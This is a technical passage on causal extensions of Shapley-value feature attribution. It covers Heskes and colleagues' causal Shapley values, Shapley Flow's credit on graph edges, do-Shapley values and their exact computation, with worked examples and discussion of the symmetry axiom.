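Heskes and colleagues tested the method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on seven features: a time trend, two variables for the season, and four for the weather. They placed the trend first in the causal order, then the season, then the weather. The marginal values attributed the predictions mostly to temperature, while the causal values attributed much more of the high rentals in summer and low rentals in winter to the season.

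They also compared two days in 2012 with almost the same temperature, 13 degrees in October and 13.27 in December. The model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. That temperature is low for October and high for December, but the marginal values were nearly the same for both days. The asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season, and the causal values split the weight between the season and the temperature.

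In a second example, they trained a small neural network to recognise dementia or mild cognitive impairment from age, gender, education, the genetic risk factor APOE4 and three biological markers. The features depended on one another only weakly, so the marginal and causal values were similar. The asymmetric values separated patients with different numbers of APOE4 copies more clearly, because the gene came before the amyloid marker it affects and so received all the credit for that path.

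These examples show that the choice of method matters little unless features are strongly related, but they do not show which explanation is right. Heskes and colleagues argue for their method from psychological theories of explanation, and they write that user studies still have to confirm that it meets people's needs.

### Credit on the arrows of a graph

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object that causal Shapley values force a cause to share credit with its effects, so a feature looks less important just because the graph also contains variables downstream of it. For example, a model might use only X₄ in a chain of four copies, X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄. Setting any of the four has the full effect on the prediction, so equal weights give each a quarter of the credit. With only two copies, each would get half.

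Their method gives credit to the arrows, or edges, instead of the features. It compares an input with a background input, and each edge passes on a variable's new value. An algorithm follows the edges from the root causes to the output, exploring each path to its end before starting the next. Whenever the output changes, every edge on the current path gets credit for the change, and the method averages these credits over all the orders in which the algorithm can explore the edges. In the chain of copies, every edge gets the full credit. For any boundary that separates the root causes from the output, the credits of the edges crossing it add up to the change in the prediction, but the credits of all the edges together do not.

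Wang and colleagues used linear models to compare the results of four methods with the true direct and indirect effects of each feature. In health data on 9,932 people, marginal Shapley values had an average error of 0.8 for indirect effects and 0 for direct effects. The errors were 0.9 and 1.3 for conditional Shapley values, 0.6 and 1.5 for asymmetric ones, and 0 for both effects with Shapley Flow. The test favors methods that report direct and indirect effects separately, and it leaves out causal Shapley values, which can also do this.

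Shapley Flow has no symmetry axiom. Wang and colleagues prove uniqueness from efficiency, linearity, a null-player condition for edges and a requirement that an edge's credit not depend on the chosen boundary. They write that their formulation encodes symmetry, and it does so through efficiency, which they define for general games as an equally weighted average over all permitted orders. For an actual model, every order ends at the same prediction, so the weights don't affect the total, but the uniqueness proof relies on artificial games in which the total depends on the weights.

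Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two inputs is 1, and both inputs change from 0 to 1. The edge that transmits first changes the output, so weighting the two orders equally gives each edge ½. A single fixed order would give 1 and 0, and for actual models it would also satisfy all the conditions. Equal treatment is therefore still a premise, but it is contained in another axiom. Scott Lundberg co-wrote both this paper and the 2017 SHAP paper. This paper notes that the ordinary Shapley value requires a symmetry axiom, but that remark concerns Shapley's own list of axioms, so it is not a retraction of the 2017 claim that consistency makes symmetry redundant.

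### do-Shapley values

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, use the causal Shapley value formula to explain real outcomes as well as model outputs. For example, a video streaming company might want to know how sales calls, discounts and bugs contribute to keeping customers. Unlike a model's output, a real outcome can't be computed for arbitrary inputs, so the method needs a full causal graph and has to estimate the interventional averages from data.

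Jung and colleagues restate symmetry for interventions. Under their "causal symmetry", two features get equal contributions if setting either one leads to the same distribution of outcomes, whichever other features we also set. The other axioms are that the contributions add up to the total, that a causally irrelevant feature gets 0, and that the contributions of any set of features approximate the effect of setting those features, as measured by a weighted sum of squared errors.

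With two features, it is easy to see what causal symmetry adds. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the positive weights on the errors for the two single-feature sets, and let I be the interaction term. If the contributions have to add up to v(12), the best approximation is

φ₁ = v(1) + I × ω₂ / (ω₁ + ω₂)

and φ₂ gets the rest. Any fixed split of the interaction term, short of giving it all to one feature, is possible, and an irrelevant feature still gets 0 because then I = 0. Causal symmetry makes the two weights equal. Jung and colleagues state this premise openly, so their uniqueness theorem does not have the gap in SHAP's.

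*The Counterfactual-Shapley Value* (2022) also lists symmetry among its axioms, restated for counterfactual outcomes. Its method explains a change in one observed outcome, so it holds the unobserved influences fixed, whereas do-Shapley values average over them.

Do-Shapley values are hard to compute mainly because they can require estimating a separate average for every set of features. Parafita and colleagues train a single model of the whole causal graph instead of estimating each set separately. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, use the fact that many sets have the same value. If every path from X₁ to the outcome passes through X₃, setting X₁ changes nothing once X₃ is set. In a chain of 20 features leading to the outcome, a set's value depends only on its feature closest to the outcome, so the 1,048,576 sets have at most 21 different values,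 including the baseline. In some other graphs, every set can have a different value.

Witter and colleagues also prove that if observational data can determine the effect of setting each feature alone, the same data can determine the effect of setting any combination. With 20 features, a user can therefore check 20 interventions before starting, instead of about a million. The savings come from the causal graph, not the equal weights, and Witter and colleagues note that the same approach works for the Banzhaf value with different weights.
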